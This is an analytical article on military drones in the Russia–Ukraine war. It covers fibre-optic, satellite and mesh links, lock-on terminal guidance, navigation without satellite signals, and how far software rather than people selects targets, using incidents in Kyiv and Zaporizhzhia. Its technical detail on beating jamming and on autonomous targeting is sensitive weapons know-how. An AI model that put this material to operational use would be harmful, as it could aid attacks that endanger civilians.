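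A mesh network, in which many drones relay messages, keeps working when one of them fails because the traffic can take another route. Each extra hop adds delay and uses more of the spectrum, and the last drone in the chain still has to receive its neighbour's signal despite any jammer at the target. Molloy reports that Russian drones have also used Ukrainian mobile networks through local SIM cards. The defender can restrict those networks, but doing so disrupts service for everyone else who uses them. Russia has limited its own mobile internet because of Ukrainian drones, and the Kyiv Independent found no apparent effect on the drones' ability to find targets.

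### Satellite and optical links

A satellite link removes the limit on distance. The terminal's antenna points at the sky, so a jammer on the ground has to send its noise in from the side or below. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is almost impossible to jam. Swope wrote in late 2024 that Russia was getting better at degrading it. Российская газета repeats a Russian war correspondent's claim that a new device cuts Ukrainian drones off from Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of 2.5 km. If the claim is true, a row of these devices could protect a highway, but covering a whole front would take a great many.

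The company that runs the satellites can end the service without any jamming. Russian forces have lost nearly all access to Starlink, and Lee called the loss game-changing. An army that builds its weapons around a commercial link needs the owner to keep allowing its use. A Starlink terminal also adds weight and cost, which a heavy bomber drone can bear more easily than a $350 FPV.

Optical links through the air use a narrow laser beam instead of a fibre. Radio jamming has no effect on them, and an enemy would have to shine a light almost straight into the receiver to interfere. But the two ends have to stay pointed at each other, and the beam can be blocked by fog, smoke, dust or trees, which are common near targets on the ground. A laser is better suited to linking two aircraft high above the battlefield, one of which can relay commands to weapons below.

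Pilots can also control drones through cable and satellite links together. Hydra, a system from the Ukrainian company 3DTech, controls up to five fibre-optic drones from one console, and the company is testing remote control over Starlink, according to РБК-Україна's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026). Fibre connects the drones to the launch site through the jammed area near the target, and Starlink connects the launch site, which is farther from the enemy's jammers, to the pilot. The pilot could then work well beyond the range of the strikes that have pushed drone crews back from the front.

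### ORIENT and links for large drone forces

The Pentagon tried to keep much larger forces connected. Its Replicator initiative, launched in August 2023, aimed to deliver large numbers of cheap, expendable autonomous systems by August 2025. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, announced prototype contracts for a project called Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology, or ORIENT. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that DIU chose Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat from 119 companies. The four companies were to make command and control of the Replicator systems more resilient, according to DefenseScoop.

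ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Viasat for Command & Control of Autonomous Systems* describes Viasat's contribution as connecting uncrewed systems over several transmission paths. If one path fails, traffic can move to another, so an enemy has to jam several at once. This protects the network between commanders and drones better than it protects a drone's link in the last kilometre before a defended target, where noise may swamp every radio receiver on board.

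The DIU did not disclose the contracts' value or schedule, and there seems to be no public account of how the four prototypes performed. The awards came nine months before Replicator's deadline, which left little time to build a new network into drones the Pentagon had already chosen.

On the same day, the DIU announced contracts for software that depends less on the network, evidently because the Pentagon was unwilling to rely on a constant link. Under Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, Anduril was to coordinate thousands of uncrewed systems where communications and satellite navigation are denied, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024).

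### Where a link can be kept

Swope, a former CIA employee now at CSIS, argues that no single technology will defeat jamming and that at times "the jammers win". A method that works one week may be obsolete the next, he says, so no army can guarantee human control from one mission to the next. He concludes that the United States needs machines that decide for themselves what to destroy and whom to kill. He also expects armies with such machines to jam more of the spectrum, since they will not need it themselves.

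His premise holds for radio, but his article does not consider cable, which had already been in use for nine months. His conclusion also does not follow for every weapon. If the link fails six seconds before impact, the drone only has to hold its aim on the vehicle that the pilot picked. The case for software that selects targets is stronger when the link fails before anyone has found a target.

Fibre-optic cable can keep a person in control of a small drone until impact if the target is within about 25 km. Ukraine's deliveries show that an army can do this on a large scale if it can get the fibre. Between 25 and 65 km, cable is possible but expensive and less reliable. A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres cannot carry enough cable, so it has to depend on satellites or relays, which may work for most of the route but fail near the target. Even a link too weak for video may carry a short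 order to attack or turn back.

Drones flown by cable do not compete for radio channels, but they still need pilots, which also limits how many can strike at once. With Hydra, one console can hold five drones ready, though a pilot presumably steers only one at a time through its final dive. If a commander wants a thousand drones to strike within a few minutes, there would not be enough pilots even if every link worked perfectly.

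## Drones that finish an attack after a person picks the target

The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company founded in 2023, sells a terminal guidance module for FPV drones at about $70, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). That is roughly a tenth of what 15 km of fibre-optic cable cost in May. The pilot finds a target and marks it in the video, and the module's software then steers the drone through the final dive, even if the link is lost.

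### From the pilot's mark to impact

Kateryna Bondar watched a demonstration of the module for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot searches for a target through the drone's camera, with part of the picture enlarged. When a moving truck is inside the enlarged area, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck, and the software takes control of the drone.

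Many times a second, the software finds the truck in the newest video frame, works out how far off course the drone is, and corrects the course. In The Fourth Law's version, one algorithm follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as the truck grows larger in the picture. All of this happens on board, so jamming the link in both directions doesn't interrupt it. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, a pilot who still has a link can also nudge the drone toward a weaker part of the vehicle.

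The simplest trackers store a patch of the image and look for the closest match in each new frame, without any information about what the patch shows. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares older targeting systems to the autofocus on a camera. A neural network trained on pictures of vehicles can keep tracking one through shadow and tree cover, where a patch of pixels would change too much to match.

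Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The display warns of signal loss several times early in the clip. At 56 seconds it shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and at 62 seconds the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot therefore marked the target within about six seconds of the prompt, though the search may have begun much earlier.

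The main limit on this method is that the pilot has to mark the target before the link fails. In the earlier worked example, the drone with the weaker radio stops receiving commands 1.6 km from the target. At that distance, a six-metre truck is about one pixel long in the image from a camera that shows a 90-degree view across 640 pixels. It is four pixels long at 500 metres and 19 at 100 metres. Zoom and better cameras help, and Bondar reports that recognition software now works at an average of 1 km in combat. But a Ukrainian developer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres.

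Whether a drone can lock on before jamming cuts its link depends as much on the jammer's position as on the camera. Bondar writes that Russia's portable jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on at 500 metres is outside their range. But Russia also places jammers along the front line, where they can cut the link soon after launch. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jammed area. If the link doesn't return there, nobody can mark a target and the attack fails.

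Locking onto the target is the pilot's last decision if the link fails immediately afterwards, but the pilot can still intervene while the link survives. The lock distance therefore determines the longest possible gap between the last human decision and impact. The Fourth Law told UNITED24 Media that its software takes over for the final 500 metres. WhoWhatWhy attended a company test against a moving car in which the attack began at 200 metres. The table is based on assumed speeds of 25 metres per second for the drone and 1.5 metres per second for a person walking.

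| Distance at lock-on | Example | Time to impact | How far a person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | The Fourth Law's test against a car | 8 s | 12 m |
| 500 m | The Fourth Law's stated takeover point | 20 s | 30 m |
| 1 km | ZIR, another Ukrainian module that Bondar describes | 40 s | 60 m |
| 2 km | Best-case recognition range in Bondar's study | 80 s | 120 m |

### How many drones have it

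Two years ago lock-on guidance was rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes software that also completes the flight after a pilot selects a target. It had sold just over 15,000 copies by that autumn and delivered more than 10,000 of them, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor.

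By 2026 the feature was common, though nobody seems to have published a total. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst and former drone operator in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider in August that a significant share of the country's modern drones could lock on to a target (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

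The Fourth Law has been vague about how many of its modules it has supplied. It and the manufacturer Vyriy Drone began mass-producing FPV drones equipped with the module in September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, and it has said it could make hundreds of thousands of modules a month. Yet in IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026), published in March, the company would say only that it had sent "more than thousands" to the troops. More than 50 Ukrainian units were using its systems by April. In July Ukraine approved the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with the company's module, for military use, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported in late October that dozens of units were flying the company's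 own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1.

The most definite number for 2026 is for a different weapon, the Hornet, an American-designed loitering munition with a range of over 200 km. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Zhluktenko says that a Hornet's operator connects through Starlink and may lose the signal when the drone turns sharply or dives steeply. The target lock then completes the attack, even without jamming.

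Russia's nearest equivalent is the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. Its developers showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. They say it strikes on its own after an operator has chosen the target, and that its autopilot needs neither satellite navigation nor a communications link. There seems to be no public count of Tyuviks delivered or targets hit, so outsiders must rely almost entirely on the developers' description.

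### The claim of 70 to 80 per cent

The most quoted figure for what such guidance achieves comes from Bondar's study, which states that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of between five and ten.

These figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Bondar writes that several of them, from different military organisations and companies, agreed on the numbers. The study cites no trial, sample size or count of sorties. Some interviewees sold the technology, and others may have been repeating a number already in circulation. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official had predicted to Reuters that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 per cent.

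A year later, DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported preliminary data from one brigade in which hit rates rose from 20 to 80 per cent with The Fourth Law's modules. The data apparently came from a Kyiv Independent investigation. By April 2026 the site was calling the same result "brigade-level data", which sounds broader. Neither article gives the number of flights or says whether the same pilots flew with and without the module against similar targets.

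The improvement depends heavily on a unit's starting hit rate. Bondar summarises it as three to four times more hits, which fits a unit that starts at 20 per cent, but one that starts at 10 per cent would get seven or eight times as many. She also reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so a 75 per cent hit rate would give them 1.5 to 2.5 times as many hits. The Fourth Law has advertised improvements of two to five times, but a fivefold gain is possible only for a unit that starts at 20 per cent or less.

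A success rate of 80 per cent would be hard to reach, judging by Jajcay's log of his own team's sorties. Removing enemy jamming alone would have raised the team's rate from 43 to about 62 per cent. Guidance can also correct pilot error, but it cannot prevent warhead failures, and about 10 of every 53 drones that reached their targets did not explode. Even if every drone had reached its target, only 81 per cent of sorties would have succeeded by Jajcay's definition. The claimed rates are more plausible if they count all drones that reach the target, or if fuses have improved since.

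Crews also have trouble counting hits under jamming, which is when they need the module. A drone that loses its video link can't show the impact, so another drone has to check. Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, told Reuters that heavy jamming around valuable targets often kept crews from confirming hits. He could confirm three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. A pilot with the call sign Mex told The Gaze that he could not have reached what appeared to be a tank 20 km away without the guidance. That is good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it does.

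The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. The developer who complained about FPV cameras had been testing machine vision for almost two years, and called it "raw" and mediocre on the small drones used at the front. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones but had trouble following moving targets. Manufacturers, however, told Bondar that VGI-9 could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. Both accounts may be accurate if the manufacturers were describing the best result on a test range and the developer was describing typical performance at the front.

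Later evidence has superseded the institute's judgement about scale but has not settled the hit rate. Axe writes that the technology largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, and the strikes on Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026 support him on longer-range drones. But the Unmanned Systems Forces' results rose only from 20 to 26 targets per hundred sorties between their first seven months and autumn 2026. Reconnaissance flights lower the earlier figure, and drones without the module lower both. Even so, if the hit rate of the force's typical strike drone had risen from 15 to 75 per cent, its results would probably have changed more.

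Commanders can reasonably buy the module even if they don't believe the claim. At Jajcay's figure of $500 per sortie, a $70 module adds 14 per cent to the cost, and it pays for itself if the hit rate rises from 43 to 49 per cent. Adding 15 km of fibre instead, at the May price, would make each sortie about two and a half times as expensive.

### Does the person still choose?

Zhluktenko says that in an ordinary lock-on attack, the operator makes the final choice of target, while the software recognises the object, follows it and steers. Under the US definition, a weapon that works this way is semi-autonomous.

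The pilot may have little information when choosing a target. A truck only four pixels long on the screen could belong to an army or a farmer, and the pilot has to judge from the road, the traffic and what other drones have seen. The software may also have proposed the target. Bondar writes that ZIR detects and locks on to targets automatically, and that it can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry and tanks. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics says that such functions also allow one operator to control more drones at once. A pilot controlling several drones has less time to question each target.

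Bondar also writes that operators can override the autonomous functions, and an interviewee told GZERO Media that the common view in Ukraine is that a human must be able to stop a strike. A locked-on drone that has lost its command link does not meet that standard because nobody can override it, and Ukrainian forces buy the module largely for this situation. The only human control left is the pilot's earlier choice of target, which depends on how well the software keeps tracking that target.

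### When the target changes after the lock

A drone can lose its target after locking on. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A tracker has to keep updating its stored image of the target, because the target looks different from closer up. If the stored image includes some of the background or a neighbouring object, the tracker can drift on to that instead. A neural network trained on vehicles is less likely to follow debris, but it may switch to the wrong truck when two similar ones pass each other.

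A drone may hit something other than the target a person picked because its tracker switched objects by mistake, which is a malfunction, or because its software was programmed to find a replacement, which is target selection. The results can look identical, and in both cases no human chose what the drone hit. Manufacturers do not seem to publish how often their trackers switch objects, although this number would be more useful than the hit rate for judging human control.

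Suppose instead that the truck drives under trees at 10 metres per second and stays hidden for five seconds. It could now be anywhere along 50 metres of road. The software can hold its course and hit the place where the truck was, steer to where it should be by now, give up, or search for it again. Bondar says only that VGI-9 keeps the drone on course. A longer search makes the drone more likely to find the right truck, but also more likely to accept a wrong one. After two seconds the software can still reasonably be said to be following the truck the pilot picked, but by the time a minute has passed it is searching for any truck.

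A tracker follows the marked object regardless of who is standing beside it. If a civilian walks up to a targeted truck, the pilot can steer the drone away only if the command link still works. The pilot may see the civilian approach but be unable to act, if the video outlasts the command link. If the drone locks on from 200 metres, the civilian must already be within about 12 metres of the truck to reach it before the drone does, and a careful pilot would probably have noticed them. If it locks on from 2 km, the civilian could start from 120 metres away, perhaps inside a house.

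Surrender is a harder case because the target itself becomes protected. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and it requires attackers to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones by raising their hands to the camera. A tracker locked on to a soldier will most likely treat the raised arms as a change in the shape it is following. The attackers need a video link to see the surrender and a command link to call off the strike, and jamming can cut both.

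The gap of eight to 20 seconds in the two shorter cases is no longer than the flight time of many artillery shells. The comparison is weaker when the target is a soldier who can see the drone coming and believes that somebody is watching. Pilots could reduce the risk by using the lock only against vehicles and weapons, or by marking people only at very short range. Marking late requires the link to survive closer to the jammer. Stronger jamming forces the pilot to mark the target earlier, so the attack runs longer without anyone able to stop it.

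### One truck or any truck

When a pilot marks one object, such as a truck, the software only has to track where it is. If a commander instead marks a class of objects, such as military trucks on a certain road, the software has to identify which objects belong to the class and select which of them to hit, so the drone may destroy a truck that the commander never sees.

The second task produces different errors. Suppose that 100 trucks use the road in a day and five of them are military. Software that recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian ones for military will flag about five of each. Half of its targets would be civilian, even though it classifies 95 per cent of trucks correctly. A pilot who marks a single truck can make the same mistake, but can also notice that the truck is parked at a market.

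Five trucks in a convoy that the operator can see would count as a specific group of targets under the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead gives the drone only a type of target, such as "any military truck", the drone selects which truck to attack.

The same camera and computer can be used both to finish an attack on a target a person has picked and to pick the target automatically. Automatic targeting is one of the later steps in The Fourth Law's published plan. In April 2026, its sister company Odd Systems was testing drones that strike targets from a preloaded database within a fixed area. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones that can pick a target from a database, lock on and strike with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Bondar told IEEE Spectrum in March that forces were afraid to deploy drones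 that collaborate in the air because the risk of a mistake was too high.

Outsiders may be unable to tell after an attack which mode a drone was using. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition code in the wreckage of a drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. They could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it. According to Bondar, Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs.

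## Long-range drones that navigate and recognise targets without a link

A lock-on module only helps a drone already within sight of its target. A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres must first reach its target, usually through areas where the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the control link. Its makers can enable it to navigate despite the jamming without letting software choose what it attacks. Reports of "autonomous" long-range drones often confuse navigation with target selection, partly because the same camera and computer can do both.

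### Finding the way without satellites

In inertial navigation, onboard sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the measurements to estimate its speed and position. The method needs no outside signal, so a jammer has nothing to drown out. But every small measurement error stays in the sum. If the sensors misread acceleration by a constant amount *a*, the error in position after time *t* is

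½ × a × t²

An error of one-thousandth of gravity in measured acceleration puts the drone about 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. An airspeed sensor and a compass make the error grow more slowly, but neither measures the wind, so an unnoticed crosswind of 3 metres per second still carries the drone 1.8 km off course in ten minutes.

Timofiy Yurkov, co-founder of a Ukrainian company that makes jammers, says in UNITED24 Media's *Jet-Powered Geran-5 and Shaheds Mark a New Phase of Russia’s Air Terror* that drones without a satellite signal can miss by kilometres. If defenders jam a drone early enough, he says, it comes down in an empty field or a non-residential area instead of on its target. A drone jammed over a city could just as easily hit an apartment building.

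Yurkov adds that speed doesn't protect a drone from jamming, because radio waves reach a fast drone as easily as a slow one. But a faster drone has less time to build up errors. The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* puts the top speed of a jet-powered model at about 480 km/h, twice that of the propeller-driven Geran-2. If the last 20 km before the target are jammed, the slower drone takes five minutes to cross them and drifts about 440 metres by the formula above, while the faster one takes half as long and drifts about 110 metres.

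Russia has also made the Geran's satellite navigation harder to jam. The drone's antennas combine several elements to cancel noise from particular directions, and each extra element deals with one more jammer. According to CSIS, the number of elements rose from four in 2023 to 16 in 2025 as Ukrainian jamming improved. Even so, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* reports that Ukrainian sources also think the Geran-2 can work out its position from mobile phone masts when satellite signals fail.

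Image matching uses a camera to correct inertial errors. The software compares the camera's view with stored satellite pictures of the area where the drone should be, looking for the place where roads, rivers and other features line up. A match resets the error to almost nothing. The longer the drone goes without one, the larger the area the software has to search. With the sensor error above, it would have to search about 1,000 square metres after one minute and 10 square kilometres after ten. Cloud, fresh snow or open water can therefore make matching harder even after the drone has passed them.

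Russian Geran drones now carry stored Google map imagery for navigation, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's president. Murdoch (2026) reports his warning in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Jammers may still have some effect on such systems. РБК-Україна reports that Ukrainian equipment disrupts the radio altimeters and optical navigation of Russian cruise missiles. The loss of altimeter readings may be part of the reason the optical navigation fails, because image-matching software needs the missile's height to scale the picture.

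### Flying to a point that a planner chose

None of these methods recognises a target. Software that matches a bend in a river to a stored picture does not determine whether the building beside it is a barracks or a school.

The Gerans that Russia first used in 2022 relied on navigation alone. CSIS describes them as flying preprogrammed routes by satellite and inertial navigation, with no means of reporting back. At 240 km/h, a drone takes three hours to reach a target 720 km away, and nobody can recall it during the flight. If the target has moved since a planner chose the coordinates, the drone hits the place where it used to be. The method therefore suits power stations and warehouses much better than trucks.

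Such a drone does not choose its target, and under the US definition a person has selected what it attacks. It can still kill the wrong people if the planner's information is out of date or the drone drifts off course.

Newer Gerans make some decisions in flight. In April 2026 they began dodging Ukrainian interceptor drones, apparently with the help of a camera, according to NV's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities*. This evasion involves a good deal of autonomy but does not affect which target the drone attacks.

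### The jamming over Kyiv

In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting Geran drones with mesh radios so that operators could search for targets and redirect the drones during flight. By April 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force had recorded cases of operators steering Shaheds at cars and mobile air-defence teams, as RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026) reports.

A version called the Seeker also has target lock. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026), the operator marks a truck or locomotive when the drone is about a kilometre away, and the software flies it the rest of the way. The lock doesn't help if jamming breaks the link before the operator marks the target.

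Ukraine then jammed the mesh radios over all of Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, cited in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026), manufacturers and government agencies installed antennas at hundreds of sites in a few weeks. He says this forced the Russians to pause, modify their drones and look for other technical solutions.

On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs by day, killing nine people and injuring nearly 50. Beskrestnov said that one "dome" of jamming now blocked satellite navigation over the city and another blocked radio control, so the drones were striking practically at random with their autonomous guidance. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) adds that, according to him, a Shahed that loses its operator normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but the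 drones behaved differently that day.

"Autonomous guidance" could mean several things here. The drones may have flown toward coordinates with a growing inertial error and hit whatever was there when they came down. They may have dived soon after losing the link, which would fit the headline of *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) that they now strike wherever they happen to be. Some may have used image matching to reach exactly the place a planner wanted. Or software may have looked for a suitable building or vehicle and picked one. Only in that last case would the drones have selected their own targets.

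NV writes that the jamming forced the drones to select targets with onboard systems, but its quotes from Beskrestnov mention only guidance, and his evidence is the day's events. The damage does look scattered, and included four apartment buildings, a school or college, the National Opera House, the German embassy and 37 vehicles. But UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* appears to place the opera house and the embassy in one incident at about four in the afternoon, so there may have been fewer separate hits than the list suggests. Nobody has published an analysis of the wreckage.

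Beskrestnov's description of what Shaheds normally do after losing their link matters more for human control than the attack itself. If they routinely search for a target without their operator, jamming turns a remotely piloted weapon into an autonomous one, and the time between the last human decision and impact is limited only by fuel. CSIS lists a camera with built-in computer vision among those found on Gerans, so such a search is technically possible. But according to thepublic.info's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones*, Ukrainian military intelligence published the components of the newer Geran-4 without specifically confirming the automatic guidance that Beskrestnov reported.

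Some of the operators whom the jamming cut off had steered drones at cars, so their control had not been protecting civilians. The jamming took away Russia's ability to hit the targets it wanted. In return, Ukraine accepted that the drones would come down somewhere else in the city, much as in the case Nijs imagined. Beskrestnov himself says that jamming can neither bring a Shahed down nor steer it to a particular area. Kyiv therefore still needs imported missiles.

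### Ukraine's account of its own strikes

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described how its drones attack Russian supply lines up to 200 km behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* sets out the steps. Planners use AI to choose a route around known jammers and air defences. An operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer works out the drone's position by matching the terrain to satellite images and searches the video for military equipment. It puts a tracking marker on a valid target, and the drone then dives.

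On this account, a person chooses the area and the kind of target, and software chooses the individual truck. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the US definition. The ministry's description doesn't mention an operator approving the marker before the dive, although a press summary could easily leave out that step. The description also doesn't give the size of the grid, so nobody can estimate how long the drone searches or how many civilian vehicles it is likely to encounter.

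Zhluktenko, the former drone operator, describes a larger human role, in which the operator makes the final choice. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov corps, which created the campaign, explains how AI helps identify and hit targets. That description could apply whether or not the operator makes the final choice. The practice most likely varies with the drone and the quality of the connection.

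Headlines tend to say that drones choose their own targets. Головне в Україні, a Ukrainian news site, reported in September that AI drones "find and destroy targets themselves" after six of seven manufacturers passed a defence ministry trial. The trial tested modules for automatic guidance onto moving ground targets, which can work on a target that a pilot has marked.

### Molniya: evidence from wreckage

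The best physical evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* reports that the Molniya, Russia's cheap fixed-wing drone, already had automatic lock-on, which Beskrestnov had identified from intercepted video. On 3 July 2026 DSnews reported his warning that Russia had begun using an autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. 24 Канал added that drone detectors don't work against it, presumably because they rely on radio signals.

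Three days later one of these drones exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times. The group had about six drones, and none transmitted. The wrecks had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. One computer stored pictures of the terrain along the route, and its code reportedly showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

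The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drones by radio, but not evidence that the drones chose their own targets, since a drone can use the same camera and computer to follow stored terrain pictures to fixed coordinates. The claim that they did depends on the code, which outside experts do not seem to have examined publicly. Meduza also notes that The New York Times photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

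Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. If this is right, a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software could choose only among the tanks there. It did not choose the people who died. A lawyer could plausibly call those tanks a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US definition. "Fully autonomous" would fit better if the code allowed the drone to attack other things when it found no tanks, which the published accounts do not address.

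### Bumblebee and the test near Bakhmut

The Khartiia brigade's Bumblebee drone comes from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, according to LB.ua. The brigade's soldiers have said that the drone can attack without a pilot, but there seem to be no published cases of one selecting and hitting a target that way, or figures on how often crews use that mode.

The 2024 test near Bakhmut went furthest in removing people from the decision to attack. The information comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports the result as fact. In InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), Kokhanovskyi says quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, says the test was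 a one-off.

Nobody watched the drones attack. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers in the area, and the company concluded that its drones had killed them. They may have, but artillery and ordinary drones were also killing soldiers near Bakhmut. The account gives no indication of what the other drones hit. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same report said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

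The table covers the same four questions for each case. The time for the Molniya is based on an assumed flight of 30 km at 25 metres per second.

| Drone | Link lost, and when | Who chooses the target | Last human decision to impact | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Geran | Satellite navigation, wherever defenders jam it; no control link | A planner | Up to several hours | Does not search; hits at or near the coordinates |
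| Geran with mesh radio | Control link, on reaching the jammed city | An operator; after link loss, reportedly software | Seconds with a link; without one, as long as the fuel lasts | Reportedly searches until the fuel runs out |
| Ukrainian drone in the ministry's account | Satellite navigation en route; control link near the target | Software, within a grid that a person designated | Not stated | Not stated |
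| Autonomous Molniya | No control link after launch | A person chose the site; software reportedly chose the object | About 20 minutes | Not known |
| Bumblebee without a pilot | Control link, when jammed | Software, from a database | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column has the fewest entries, even though a drone that crashes in a field when it finds no tank is far less dangerous than one that goes on to the next object in its database.

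### Decoys and paint

Recognition software compares the camera image with patterns learned from training pictures and accepts an object that scores high enough. Decoys are built to score highly, and paint can make a real vehicle score badly. Russian forces have painted trucks with bold zebra stripes for this purpose, which makes them easier for a person to notice but may confuse software trained on plain trucks. If Ukraine retrains its software on pictures of striped trucks, the stripes will help it identify military vehicles.

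Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat, but it has not published an error rate. Suppose a road has 10 military trucks and 30 decoys, and the software accepts nine of the trucks and six of the decoys as targets. Six of the 15 strikes, or 40 per cent, would then be wasted. A stricter threshold might reduce the number of decoys accepted to one or two, but the software might also miss four of the trucks.

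An army whose drones miss striped trucks can lower the threshold, but the software will then accept vehicles that look less like its training pictures, and some of those will be civilian. A pilot with live video can circle and look for wheel tracks or a driver, while a drone without a link has only the score unless its programmers have programmed it to check for such signs.

### Wrong targets and missing evidence

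Nobody has published a count of how often drones that select their own targets have hit the wrong ones. The known error in Zaporizhzhia was a failure to fly around a building, and nobody outside Russia can say which hits in Kyiv were errors. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those attacks. The lack of known deaths may reflect careful testing, or Ukraine may be unable to see the results easily in Russian-held territory.

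Some strikes on civilians are deliberate. According to a Hudson Institute assessment cited by Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has told its drone formations to hit petrol stations, buses and passenger cars near the front. Software trained to recognise buses would then be working as intended when it hit one. By contrast, РБК-Україна reports a view from Ukraine's drone industry that AI should not choose targets because it may mistake a civilian for a soldier.

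There is firm evidence that long-range drones can reach fixed coordinates without a control link, and that some carry software able to recognise objects. There is reasonably good evidence that Russia has sent Molniyas into a city with such software and no means of contacting an operator. There is only thin public evidence that software has chosen and hit a target that no person had singled out. It consists mainly of a manufacturer's inference from two bodies and the reading of the damage in Kyiv by one adviser, Beskrestnov. He is also the source for the Seeker, the Geran's image navigation and the large-scale use of autonomous Molniyas, so several news reports that seem to confirm each other all rely on him.

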